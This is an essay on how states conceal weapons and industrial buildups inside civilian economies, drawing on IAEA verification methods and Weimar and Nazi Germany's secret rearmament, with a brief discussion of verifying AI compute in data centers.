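# Hiding industrial and weapons buildups inside civilian economies, from Weimar Germany to AI data centers

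## What a state can hide inside a civilian economy, and how others look for it

A government can hide a buildup of weapons, or of the industry to make them, from its rivals at fenced or underground sites, or inside the civilian economy, where a factory, a budget line or a trained workforce already has an innocent explanation. Many governments have combined the two. Germany did so when it rearmed after the First World War, and so did the Soviet Union with Biopreparat, a biological weapons program inside its pharmaceutical industry. Governments now also treat AI chips as a strategic asset, which raises the question of whether a state could pass off a buildup of computing power as normal growth in cloud services and industry.

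### Existence, purpose and scale

Outsiders may not know that something exists, what it is for, or how big it is. A tax inspector faces all three problems. A foreign bank account that the inspector has never heard of has a hidden existence. A restaurant on the main street that its owner uses to launder money has a hidden purpose, and the inspector can eat there every week without discovering this. If the restaurant serves two hundred dinners a night and the owner declares eighty, the owner is hiding its scale.

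The kinds sometimes overlap. A secret production line in a well-known factory is a case of hidden existence if one considers the line, and of hidden scale if one considers the factory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, still divides its work in much the same way. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists three tasks for inspectors. They must detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in a country, which is a search for hidden existence. They must also detect undeclared production at plants the state has declared, which roughly corresponds to hidden purpose. The third task is to detect the diversion of declared material, which is closest to hidden scale because it shows up as a discrepancy in quantity.

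### Dual-use technology, cover and mobilization capacity

To hide a military purpose, a state relies on dual-use technology, which can serve civilian and military ends with little or no change. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so they ask how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart. They judge this by the technology's physical properties, the overlap between its civilian and military development, how its owners deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. An outsider can tell a warship from a freighter by its size, shape and material, but a drone for filming weddings may look just like one for spotting artillery targets.

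The CIA's *Spy Glossary* defines cover as a false identity or explanation, which fits a spy better than a factory. In an industrial program, cover is any civilian activity, real or pretended, that explains away a facility, a purchase, a payment or a job. An airline that really carries passengers has legitimate reasons to employ pilots, buy engines and run repair shops, and no amount of checking will show those reasons to be false. But real cover takes work, since somebody has to run the airline, and a machine built to pass as civilian often does its military job worse. Vaynman and Volpe note that a metal warship could once pass for a merchant vessel only after modifications that degraded its performance.

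Mobilization capacity is civilian plant that a state builds, or keeps ready, to switch to weapons production on order. Harrison (2026), in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, distinguishes deploying existing forces from strategic mobilization, in which a country surges spending, personnel and weapons production. The foundations of strategic mobilization include industrial capacity, economic strength, workforce capacity and political will. All of this can be legitimate, which makes it hard for observers to identify preparations for weapons production. Until the order comes, the plant remains civilian, and there may be nothing to find except a conversion plan or stored machine tools. If conversion is slow, observers have more time to notice it.

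AI data centers may be the newest case of a buildup hidden inside a civilian economy. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) measure it either as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP per second). Because AI chips differ in power, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the compute of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. Training builds an AI model, and inference runs the finished model for users or for other work.

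### Deception with true and false information

Secrecy is only one part of deception. Michael Bennett and Edward Waltz, two writers on counterdeception, sort deceptive acts by whether the deceiver reveals or conceals something, and by whether it is fact or fiction. The examples in the table involve an invented country that makes artillery shells in a tractor factory.

| | Fact | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
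| **Reveal** | The ministry shows foreign journalists the hall where workers really do build tractors. | The ministry publishes a payroll that lists the shell makers as tractor mechanics. |
| **Conceal** | Guards keep visitors away from the back hall, where the shells are. | A small office coaches managers so that nobody notices the false payroll, and the office itself appears on no chart. |

Revealing a fact belongs in the table because a real civilian business can provide cover for its owner. The journalists accurately reported the tractors they saw. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) notes more generally that people can deceive without explicit lying, by managing appearances. Revealing a fiction can serve as a bluff as well as a disguise. A weak state may parade weapons that do not work, so observers can overestimate a hidden program as easily as they underestimate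 it.

Hiding that a cover story is false matters most in programs that last for years. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) describes long-term deceptions that involved thousands of people. A group that large cannot keep to one story unless someone coordinates it. The coordinating office is therefore a valuable clue for observers, but not a conclusive one, since an honest state under inspection also needs an office to deal with the inspectors.

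### Five ways of looking

Inspection works best at sites the inspectors already know about, where they can compare records with stocks, take samples and arrive unannounced. These methods are good at finding hidden scale and fairly good at finding hidden purpose. Suppose a plant declares 100 identical containers of nuclear material. The IAEA's rule for how many to check is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of containers, D is the number the operator would have to empty to obtain a worrying amount, and β is the accepted chance of missing every empty one. For a 90 percent chance of success (β = 0.1), inspectors must check 37 containers if the operator needed to empty five, and 90 if emptying one would be enough. But N includes only declared containers, so the calculation leaves out any held in an undeclared facility, a site that the state was obliged to report and did not.

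The IAEA's results reflect this weakness. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 137 states that had accepted both comprehensive inspection and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. States can also have innocent reasons for resisting inspection. An inspector who checks one drone factory may learn a good deal about other drones, both military and commercial. Vaynman and Volpe examined twenty-four weapons technologies and found that states had failed to reach arms control agreements on almost all of those that were both widely used and hard to tell from civilian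 versions.

Overhead imagery, from satellites or aircraft, has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Satellites need no permission from the state below, and analysts can search whole regions for new construction, so imagery is good at finding large hidden sites. It also gives a rough idea of scale, from the size of a building or its cooling plant. It is weak at revealing what a site is for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate satellite detection of data center construction as highly feasible, but they think the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other ones. Infrared images may also show that a data center is operating, since constantly cooled chips keep it in a narrow temperature range through the day, but they don't show what the chips are computing. Imagery is most useful for deciding where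 to send inspectors, and Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend that combination. They concede that inspectors would still struggle with underwater sites, or with other sites that are both well hidden and strictly secured.

Material accounting compares what a state produced or imported with what inspectors can locate. The nuclear term for the gap is "material unaccounted for", which the European Nuclear Society defines as the difference between the real inventory and the account books. In a simple plant, it equals opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock. Some gap is normal because every measurement carries error, and a careful thief can hide a theft within that error. If a plant's combined uncertainty (one standard deviation) is 50 kilograms, a loss of 60 kilograms falls well within two standard deviations of zero, and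 a standard test would not flag it. At a smaller plant with an uncertainty of 5 kilograms, the same loss would be unmistakable. Accounting is therefore good at detecting hidden scale where measurement is precise. It can also hint at hidden existence, because missing material must have gone somewhere. It is bad at detecting hidden purpose if the material never moves, because an auditor can count every chip in a data center and still not know what the chips are for.

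Analysts search budgets and economy-wide statistics for spending with no visible product, or for output and electricity use that do not match. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes energy monitoring and the analysis of customs data on key components, and notes that economists already use energy consumption to check official economic figures. Such methods can reveal a buildup whose scale is hidden, provided that it is large relative to the economy. However, the figures come largely from the government under suspicion, which can overstate the price of spare parts in a public budget and spend the difference elsewhere. Trading partners' export records and independent measurements of power use are harder for that government to falsify. Purpose is harder to detect than scale, since a purchase of steel or transformers looks the same whatever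 the buyer intends.

Human sources, such as defectors, spies, whistleblowers and other insiders, are the best means of finding a hidden purpose, because they can report what managers said and what is made in the back hall. They can also reveal a site that nobody was looking for. A data center alone involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, as Scher and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and any of them might talk. It is harder to learn a program's scale from insiders, because security services divide the work so that each person learns only what the job requires. A technician from one building may have no idea how many others there are. People also misremember, exaggerate and invent. Wasil and colleagues suggest financial rewards for verified information; without verification,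 the rewards would also pay for made-up claims.

### Missed programs and false alarms

With any of these methods, an observer can miss a program that exists or raise a false alarm by suspecting one that doesn't. The two errors are linked, as an airport baggage scanner shows. The scanner measures some physical property of each bag and sounds an alarm above a chosen value. The National Academies explain that this threshold determines both how often the machine detects explosives and how often it flags harmless bags. If staff lower it, they will catch more bombs but also search more harmless bags.

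*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) works out what this means between states, using a treaty that limits the size of nuclear tests. One side, Blue, challenges the other, Red, whenever a test's measured size exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes Blue more likely to challenge a violation but less likely to accept compliance. Red most prefers to cheat unnoticed, then to comply and be accepted, then to cheat and be challenged, and least of all to comply and be challenged. For illustration, these outcomes are worth 10, 8, 2 and 0 to Red. If Blue has an 80% chance of challenging a violation and a 90% chance of accepting compliance, complying is worth 7.2 to Red on average and cheating 3.6, so Red complies. If Blue becomes so suspicious that it challenges every test, complying is worth 0 and cheating 2, so Red does better by cheating.

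On this account, false alarms embarrass the accuser and also remove the reward for good behavior. The result depends on Red knowing the threshold and Blue sticking to it, conditions that are hard for rival governments to meet. Weissenberger also considers a Red that would comply in any case and a Red that nothing can deter. When Blue is nearly certain that it faces the first type, less verification, or even none, can be the better policy.

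A large civilian economy also makes false alarms more likely because it has so many plants to check. Suppose that 1,000 plants could house a weapons program and that one does. A test that detects a weapons plant 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags a civilian plant 1 percent of the time will flag about ten civilian plants, so roughly one flag in twelve will be correct. Observers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but this makes them more likely to miss the real program.

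To reduce false alarms and missed violations at the same time, inspectors need better evidence. In the IAEA's statistical terms, more data reduces the overlap between the results expected from a compliant plant and those expected from one that is violating the rules. A state increases that overlap when it places a secret production line in an industry with poor bookkeeping, irregular output and thousands of similar buildings, which makes the violating plant's results look ordinary.

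## Germany under inspection, 1919–1927

Few inspectors have had wider legal powers than the Allied officers sent to Germany after the First World War. They could go anywhere in the country as often as they liked, at Germany's expense, and they watched Germany destroy millions of weapons. Yet the German armed forces kept designing submarines and training military pilots, mostly by moving the work to places that the inspectors had no right to inspect or had already left.

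### The treaty limits and the Control Commission

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, set military limits that an outsider could check by counting. The army clauses, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty*, allowed 100,000 soldiers, no more than 4,000 of them officers, and dissolved the General Staff, the army's central planning body. The navy could keep 15,000 men and a small surface fleet with six battleships but no submarines, according to the annotated text in the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*. Germany could have no air force and no tanks.

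The Treaty of Versailles did not limit Germany's military budget, although Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander, had wanted it to. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) notes that Germany took advantage of this by investing heavily in military research.

Three Allied commissions, for the army, the navy and aviation, checked compliance. The largest was the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission (the Control Commission), with 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US arms control agency, judge this too few for the job. Article 205 let the inspectors visit "any point whatever in German territory", but the Commission had less power than its English name suggests. The French word *contrôle* means checking or auditing, and the Commission could do little else. The German government had to carry out the disarmament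 itself, and when it stalled, the inspectors could only ask the Allied governments to apply pressure.

The inspectors also had to decide what counted as war material, because the treaty did not define it. General Morgan, a British member of the Commission, asked whether a field kitchen or a truck qualified. Nitrogen compounds went into both fertilizer and gunpowder. General Bingham, who ran the armaments branch, admitted that the machinery for making sporting rifles was practically the same as that for military rifles. His officers ruled on such items case by case.

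A more damaging gap opened before regular inspections began. The treaty came into force only in January 1920, almost seven months after the signing, and in the meantime the German army demobilized without Allied supervision. Hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands. Germany said it had destroyed others, but nobody could confirm this. Material accounting starts from a count of the opening stock, and the Allies never obtained a reliable one. In September 1922 they were still asking Germany what it had possessed at the armistice of November 1918.

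Even so, the inspectors did well against existing weapons. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed about 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and 13,383 aircraft, according to newspaper figures that Tanner cites. He puts the total at 33,381 inspections, or about 845 a month over the thirty-nine and a half months that inspectors were at work.

The inspectors also bought information. The armaments branch paid informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of what they helped find, capped at 10,000 marks, with money the German government had to advance. It paid only for material that turned up, but false stories still came in, and inspectors chased a rumor about baby carriages that could supposedly be reassembled as machine guns. The Commission claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, roughly one for every three Germans, which is hard to believe.

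### Advance warning and the general inspection of 1924

The German government set up liaison offices called Peace Commissions, whose official job was to help the inspectors reach the sites they wanted to see. General August von Cramon, who led the army's office, had expected the Allies to travel wherever they pleased without notice, and he was astonished that they accepted German liaison officers on their visits. This let his office learn where the inspectors were going before they arrived. Although the inspectors kept the legal right to go anywhere, they spent much of their time at sites that had already received a warning.

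According to Burns and Urquidi, the liaison officers would decline to answer a question until they had consulted someone more senior, or delay a visit by saying that a crowd might attack the inspectors. Sometimes the liaison officer failed to appear, and the site commander refused to admit the Allied party without one. In January 1921 the naval inspectors complained that such obstruction had almost stopped the destruction of war material. The warnings about crowds were not always pretexts, though. In late 1922 people stoned Allied cars in two Bavarian towns.

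Inspections nearly stopped in January 1923, when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, over unpaid reparations. Germany refused to receive French or Belgian officers, the British soon declined to inspect without them, and the Commission made only three visits that year.

After months of argument, Germany agreed to a general inspection, which began on September 8, 1924. Over the next six weeks the Commission made about 800 visits (almost 800 according to Burns and Urquidi, more than 800 according to other accounts). This was slower than the Commission's average pace, if the counts behind the two rates measure the same thing. The inspectors met few serious incidents but a good deal of passive resistance, especially in the Defense Ministry and among patriotic associations.

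The inspection ran into January 1925 and, by Tanner's count, involved more than 2,000 visits. Inspectors found Germany in compliance in 95 percent of cases. The violations included a General Staff working under another name, short-term recruits the treaty did not allow, factories that had not converted to civilian production, and police organized like soldiers. In June 1925 the Allies sent Germany a list of violations under thirteen headings, none of which dealt with design offices or training grounds abroad.

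### Submarines in The Hague, pilots in Lipetsk

Some equipment left Germany before the inspectors could count it. Anthony Fokker, a Dutch aircraft maker who had supplied the German air force, hid planes in barns and sent them to the Netherlands by train under tarpaulins. He saved about 120 fighters and 400 engines. He left a few airframes for the inspectors to find so that they would not suspect he had removed anything.

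Submarine design moved to the Netherlands too. In 1922 a design bureau called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw ("engineering office for shipbuilding") opened in The Hague. Three German shipyards ran it, and the German navy subsidized it. Its staff kept up with submarine technology while Germany could not build or buy submarines.

Whether this broke the treaty is uncertain. Burns and Urquidi think that making forbidden weapons abroad through private firms, even with military money, was probably a legal way around the restrictions. Naval inspectors had faced a similar question by the end of 1920, when they found a German firm building submarine conning towers, allegedly for a Dutch customer. The Germans refused to show them the drawings or stop the work. The inspectors called it a violation, but the treaty forbade Germany to construct or acquire submarines, and making a tower for export was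 arguably neither.

An air force needs airfields and room to practice, which are harder to hide than design work. The German army turned for these to the Soviet Union, which shared Germany's hostility to the postwar settlement and to Poland. *Sowing the Wind*, a War on the Rocks article by the historian Ian Johnson, who used Russian and German archives, traces the arrangement. The two states normalized relations in the Treaty of Rapallo in April 1922, and their armies secretly worked out a framework for cooperation. General Hans von Seeckt, the German army's commander, first hoped that German companies would make banned weapons in Soviet factories. Most of these ventures failed, including a large Junkers aircraft plant outside Moscow that had run up heavy losses.

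Shared military bases lasted longer. German pilots began training at an airfield in Lipetsk, southeast of Moscow, in 1924, and the Soviet air force handed the base to the Germans a year later on condition that they also train Soviet officers and mechanics. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived there before it closed in 1933. All seven German aircraft manufacturers sent prototypes for testing. The two armies also set up a tank school at Kazan and two sites for poison gas experiments. According to Johnson, the German army saved money on research because it built and tested a few prototypes instead of equipping a force.

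Keeping Lipetsk secret took routine administrative work. The army formally discharged officers while they trained there, so they traveled as civilians. A customs office at the base, rather than the usual border posts, cleared shipments, and aircraft flew in disguised as mail planes. The Defense Ministry paid for such programs by padding its budget requests to the Reichstag, the German parliament, for items like parts and labor.

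Seeckt also wanted to keep the secret from his own government. He wrote in September 1922 that even its official knowledge "must be entirely excluded". Historians disagree about how far he succeeded. War on the Rocks describes the government as largely unaware of the army's work in the Soviet Union, while Burns and Urquidi cite research finding that leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew at least in general terms about the army's secret operations.

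Civil aviation inside Germany supplied the recruits. Germany argued that it should be allowed aircraft for mail, advertising and sport, and the Allies gradually relaxed the rules. A commercial flying school trained pilots openly. Some of its graduates went on to Lipetsk, and others joined Luft Hansa, the state-backed airline founded in 1926. The Defense Ministry placed 120 former military pilots in the airline and in "advertising squadrons" under false job descriptions. The airline made good cover for them because it really carried passengers.

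The Allies dissolved their aviation commission in 1922 and replaced it with a small Committee of Guarantee, which needed German permission for most of its inspections. The committee closed in August 1926, leaving almost nobody to check German aviation. A Paris agreement that year also let Germany build high-performance aircraft for air shows and speed records, and designers could use what they learned from these in military prototypes.

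### Captain Lohmann's companies

Nearly all of the navy's secret projects between 1923 and 1927 depended on Captain Walther Lohmann, a logistics officer and the son of a shipping-line director. Lohmann ran the navy's transport division in Berlin. In early 1923 his superiors put him in charge of the "black" funds, the navy's money for secret purposes.

The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair* traces where this money came from. At least $25 million came from warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap. Under Article 189 of the treaty, Germany could use material from broken-up warships only for industrial or commercial purposes and could not sell it abroad, but the article did not restrict how the proceeds could be used. About $2.5 million more was the navy's share of funds that the Reichstag approved during the Ruhr occupation. Smaller sums from other sources added about $2.25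 million, bringing Lohmann's total to nearly $30 million.

Lohmann passed most of the money on through a private bank, the Berliner Bankverein, and bought a controlling interest in it in March 1925. On paper, an aircraft maker or shipyard that took his money was dealing with a bank, not the navy. Lohmann chose the only auditor who checked the accounts, and the auditor had no authority to ask whether a project was worth paying for.

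Much of the military spending was well judged. Lohmann subsidized the submarine bureau in The Hague, which communicated with naval headquarters through a dummy firm, Mentor Bilanz. In 1926 he and Captain Wilhelm Canaris, later the head of German military intelligence, arranged for a shipyard in Cadiz, Spain, to build a submarine to one of the bureau's designs. The project trained German technicians and gave the navy a prototype with torpedo tubes designed to avoid the large air bubble that normally gave away a submarine's position when it fired.

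Lohmann also supported the aircraft makers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach. In 1926 he bought another, Casper, to test "commercial" planes that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers. He financed a flying service, Severa, that held exercises with the fleet and taught about a dozen young naval officers a year to fly. An outline for a history of the German navy, in the Nuremberg trial transcript on PHDN (1945), lists his work as a foundation for the rapid rebuilding that began in 1935.

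Allied naval inspectors saw none of this because the Allies had withdrawn them in September 1924, before Lohmann bought the bank or the aircraft company or ordered the submarine.

By about 1926 the black funds were running low, and Lohmann tried to replace them with business profits, but he was bad at business. One of his companies tried to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, and another tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. A third, which was developing a coal-pulverizing machine, went bankrupt. In the spring of 1926 he started the Berliner Bacon Company to take the British bacon market from the Danes with a new curing process. He thought the company's fast refrigerator ships could also serve as troop transports in wartime. He had misjudged British demand, and the company was bankrupt by mid-1927.

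The most expensive failure was Phoebus, Germany's third-largest film producer. Lohmann began subsidizing it in 1924 on condition that it make patriotic films, and he hoped to use its foreign offices for spying in countries where Germany could not post a naval attaché. He also had personal reasons, since one of its directors was a close friend and the company paid a salary to a woman he was helping to support, who did no work for it.

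Phoebus had capital of about $1 million and received more than $2.5 million, as much as the navy's whole share of the Ruhr money. Lohmann told his superiors about only one of five grants, a bank loan that he persuaded them to guarantee. He assured them that another company would cover any default, but he had already promised that company in writing that it would not have to pay. In early 1927 he himself signed guarantees for two more loans on the government's behalf.

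Secrecy had made all this possible by hiding it from foreign inspectors and also from the superiors and accountants who would normally have stopped a naval officer from going into the bacon business.

### The exposure of August 1927

Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the liberal daily *Berliner Tageblatt*, uncovered the payments. He had been following the German film industry's troubles and noticed that Phoebus survived losses that should have ruined it. The company had also failed to hold its annual shareholders' meeting. By mid-July 1927 he suspected official support. He then met Isenburg, a former director who had resigned in disgust the year before, and who told him about the government guarantees. Wenkel checked the story independently and published it on August 8 and 9.

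Wenkel had found the subsidies but misread their purpose, presenting them as an attempt by the navy to strengthen the political right. He apparently did not know about the secret weapons work. His articles mentioned Lohmann's support for a boatyard, but only as help to an industry that might be useful in a war. They also mentioned the Berliner Bankverein. According to the CIA account, following that lead could have exposed most of the program. The bank's private shareholders were already angry about losses from ventures like the bacon company, and any of them might have talked.

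To prevent this, the Cabinet quickly suspended Lohmann, pressured the *Tageblatt*, and asked party leaders to keep quiet. Two radical journals pursued the story until October but lacked the contacts in the navy and industry to take it further. Lohmann had apparently taken nothing for himself, and the government retired him on a reduced pension because a court-martial would have brought more publicity. Before asking the Reichstag for money to pay off the Phoebus loans, the government announced that the defense minister and the head of the navy would resign. It also placed later secret spending under a supervisory commission.

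The foreign press missed the treaty violation largely because the scandal made sense without one. Lohmann, a naval transport officer, had wasted public money on films and bacon, a woman was involved, and ministers had taken responsibility. Nobody in the Reichstag properly asked why a transport officer was running such companies. Only one deputy, the Communist Ernst Schneller, charged that Germany had broken the treaty. He correctly said that Lohmann was involved in submarine production in Spain, but added that Germany's former enemies were helping to prepare a joint capitalist attack on the Soviet Union. Serious German newspapers ignored the speech, and the French news agency Havas reported it without comment. The American embassy in Berlin showed no curiosity about Lohmann's motives either.

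### What the Allies knew

The Control Commission closed on January 31, 1927 (Hansard, 1927), six months before the Lohmann scandal. In its final report, which War on the Rocks quotes, the Commission wrote that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming", and had spent seven years deceiving the inspectors.

According to TIME's 1927 report *Momentous Transition*, Foch publicly announced that Germany had met all its obligations, although he knew this was untrue. The Allied ambassadors sent the Commission's report to the League of Nations in July, and Hansard (1933) records that it was still in the League's archives in November 1933. That month a Belgian senator had parts of it published. The Evening Star's *Germany's Obligations* (1933) summarized these extracts, which described hidden arms, rising army budgets, militarized police, military training for the young,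 and army regulations written for the forces of a great power.

This verdict differs sharply from the 95 percent compliance figure of two years earlier because the two judgments were based on different things. Germany had scrapped millions of rifles and could do well on a checklist of treaty terms while its officers prepared for a larger army.

Until the end of 1926, the Allies' ignorance of what Germany was doing abroad explains much of their weak response to it. Tanner finds that secrecy kept the inspectors from obtaining hard evidence of German-Soviet cooperation, although there were early hints. In July 1920, for example, the German government ignored an Allied request to stop a train carrying 100 cannon and 10,000 guns back to Russia.

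Inside Germany the Allies knew much more. The Commission's charges of obstruction and secret arms stocks were public by June 1925, when the Auckland Star in New Zealand printed a Reuters report of them, *Arms in Germany* (1925). Burns and Urquidi are probably too generous in concluding that no important evasion went undetected, even if the inspectors often lacked the details. They were writing in 1968, before historians could use the Soviet archives, and they concede that people who break treaties may not leave documents about it. The Commission seems to have known what kinds of cheating went on in Germany but not the full scale, and to have known little about the work abroad.

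The Allies knew that Germany had been accused of secretly acquiring arms when they decided to end inspections in December 1926. The owner of Junkers, after his losses near Moscow, had given members of the Reichstag details of the program, and on December 3 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that German officers were secretly obtaining munitions from the Soviet Union. On December 11 the Allies announced that they would withdraw the Control Commission. The charges were then repeated in the Reichstag and confirmed by Soviet officials, and the German government fell after a vote of no confidence, but the Allies kept to their decision.

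The Allies and Germany still disagreed about a law on arms exports and some fortifications on Germany's eastern border. The Allies had wanted Germany to demolish 88 of the fortifications, and Germany had offered to demolish 20. They settled on 28 the day after the Commission closed.

The Allies knew about the most serious violation and chose not to act, mostly for political reasons. The Locarno agreements of 1925 had eased relations in western Europe, and Germany had joined the League in September 1926. General Morgan called the withdrawal, despite known violations, the price of Locarno. Britain was impatient to end the inspections, and France was more inclined to stop German rearmament but could not do so alone. The Allies had also seen in 1923 that using force could leave them knowing less. France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr over reparations, not disarmament, but the inspectors still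 lost most of two years.

The Allies had some reason to let the matter go. TIME argued that Germany had disarmed far enough to make France safe, and Burns and Urquidi conclude that secret activity up to 1932 did not significantly increase German military strength. Tanner agrees that historians have exaggerated the importance of the trained cadres, but considers the research and weapons testing more serious. Johnson gives the research and testing the most weight, arguing that by 1933 German companies were ready to mass-produce aircraft, tanks and submarines from prototypes they had tested in secret. If he is right, the small size of the German forces reassured the Allies when they should have asked how quickly those forces could grow.

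The evidence on the Lohmann affair is thinner. According to the CIA account, which was written without the British and French diplomatic reports, London and Paris more likely ignored the scandal than had intelligence services that missed its meaning. By then, only the League could order an investigation in Germany, by a majority vote of its Council, and no government ever asked for one.

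## Germany after the inspectors left, 1927–1939

After January 1927, the only foreign officers who could regularly observe the German forces were embassy military attachés, whose travel the German government could watch and restrict. Germany kept its rearmament officially secret for eight more years while spending more and more on it. In March 1935, it announced that it had an air force and began to exaggerate the force's size.

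### Secret budgets with auditors

After the Lohmann affair, in which an officer had abused secret funds with the help of a compliant accountant, the Cabinet set up a Supervisory Commission for the Secret Tasks of the Armed Forces in a series of meetings that began in November 1927. According to the CIA account, its members were the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office, and they had to approve every secret project. The navy put money diverted from its public budget into a separate "B" budget, under an ordinary budget officer who could not start or control projects. Its secret spending rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933, and nobody abused the secrecy again.

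The new arrangement carried a legal risk. In January 1927 the Defense Ministry's lawyers had warned that the Treaty of Versailles was also German law, and that the Reichstag could have ministers indicted for helping to prepare a larger army. Seeckt had wanted to keep the government officially ignorant, but now the finance minister and the chief auditor were themselves approving the violations.

The Defense Ministry also diverted 10 million reichsmarks from its padded public budget to a "blue" budget for aviation. A special branch of the audit office administered the money, which paid for airfields in parts of the country where attachés seldom traveled. In 1932 the ministry classified its officer lists for the first time, because a reader could have counted more names than the treaty allowed.

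This secret spending was small compared with the published military budget. *The imposed gift of Versailles* (Hantke and Spoerer, 2010), a study of the treaty's effect on German public finances, reports that secret rearmament in the 1920s never cost more than 10 percent of that budget. The published budget grew from 427 million reichsmarks in 1924 to 827 million in 1928, so secret rearmament cost at most 83 million in 1928. The navy's $1.7 million, roughly 7 million reichsmarks, was less than 1 percent of the 1928 budget.

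Published military spending in 1928 equaled 0.93 percent of German GDP, against 2.56 percent in France and 2.77 percent in Britain. Hantke and Spoerer estimate that a Germany free of the treaty, but on peaceful terms with its neighbors, would have spent about 2.7 percent. Adding secret spending at the full 10 percent of the published amount would have raised the German figure only to about 1.02 percent, so a foreign analyst who trusted the published total would have been nearly right about the scale of spending. Where the secret money came from padded budget items, the published total already included it, and the budget hid only what the money bought.

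### The Mefo bills

Hitler, who became chancellor in January 1933, made rearmament the top priority in the state budget, and it soon cost too much to hide by padding the budget. Moorhouse, in *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, puts arms spending at 1 percent of GDP in 1933 and 20 percent in 1938. Taxes and public loans could not have raised such sums in the first years, and a large public loan would have revealed the buildup to other governments.

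Hjalmar Schacht, president of Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, got around both problems with a shell company called Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft ("metallurgical research company"), or Mefo. Five leading German firms founded it with 1 million reichsmarks in capital, and staff from the Reichsbank and the military ran it, according to *The Mefo Operation* by Haas, Reimer and colleagues.

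In November 1945, American prosecutors explained how Mefo bills worked, as recorded in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1945). A manufacturer that had delivered guns worth 2 million reichsmarks, for example, would draw a bill of exchange on Mefo instead of charging the government. A bill of exchange is a written order to pay a sum at a later date. Mefo accepted the bill and so became the debtor. The manufacturer could sell the bill to any German bank for cash, and the bank could sell it on to the Reichsbank. Banks bought the bills because the state guaranteed them.

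On the books, Mefo, a research company, owed money to a manufacturer. The state only guaranteed the debt, so its budget showed neither the purchase nor the debt, and the Reichsbank left the bills out of its published statements. Between 1934 and 1936 the bills paid for about half of all weapons purchases, according to German History in Documents and Images. By April 1, 1938, Mefo had accepted bills for 12 billion reichsmarks, twelve thousand times its capital.

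Besides providing secrecy, Mefo was a way around the legal limit on how much credit the Reichsbank could create, according to Haas and colleagues. Schacht might therefore have wanted something like it even with no foreigners to deceive. The bills risked causing inflation because anyone holding one could present it to the Reichsbank, which would then have to put more money into circulation. Schacht had not planned for the Reichsbank to keep the bills, but it ended up holding them until the German state collapsed in May 1945.

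By 1936 the government was keeping two sets of accounts. The published "white" budget showed about 340 million reichsmarks, while the secret "black" budget, which was closer to real spending, showed over 3 billion. The white figure is less than half the open military budget for 1928, so it probably covers a narrower range of items, and the ninefold gap is only a rough guide. Still, secret spending had grown from a tenth of the published figure to several times that figure. The same office compiled both budgets, so many officials must have known that the public one was false.

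Foreigners could instead look for imports of raw materials. Hansard (1935) records that on May 22, 1935, a member of the British Parliament asked how much tungsten Germany had imported in 1933, in 1934 and in the first three months of 1935. Tungsten is used in hard steels for cutting tools and munitions. The same day, Lord Lloyd told the House of Lords that Germany was importing large quantities of every war material it could not find or synthesize at home. Exporting countries kept their own trade records, which Mefo could not conceal. The need for concealment also hampered stockpiling, according to a German study of September 1934.

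### Milk cans, tractors and airliners

Krupp, the steel and arms company in Essen, began preparing for rearmament long before Hitler took power. Under the Control Commission's supervision, it had lost about 10,000 machines, furnaces and cranes, and more than 800,000 gauges and tools, but it kept many of its skilled workers. They made padlocks, milk cans and cash registers, which managers chose to keep them practiced in working and refining metal, even when the products lost money. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 10* (1947) quotes a report in which Krupp's directors later boasted that the company was ready to begin at once when the government ordered weapons in large quantities in 1933. Its mobilization capacity consisted mostly of people, and inspectors had no grounds to object to their making cash registers.

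Krupp told the High Command of the German Armed Forces in 1940 that the policy had cost it several hundred million marks, and that it had acted without government orders. It was asking for higher prices at the time, which gave it a reason to exaggerate. But Joseph Wirth, chancellor in 1921 and 1922, recalled in a letter to Gustav Krupp that he had released considerable state funds to preserve arms technology at the firm.

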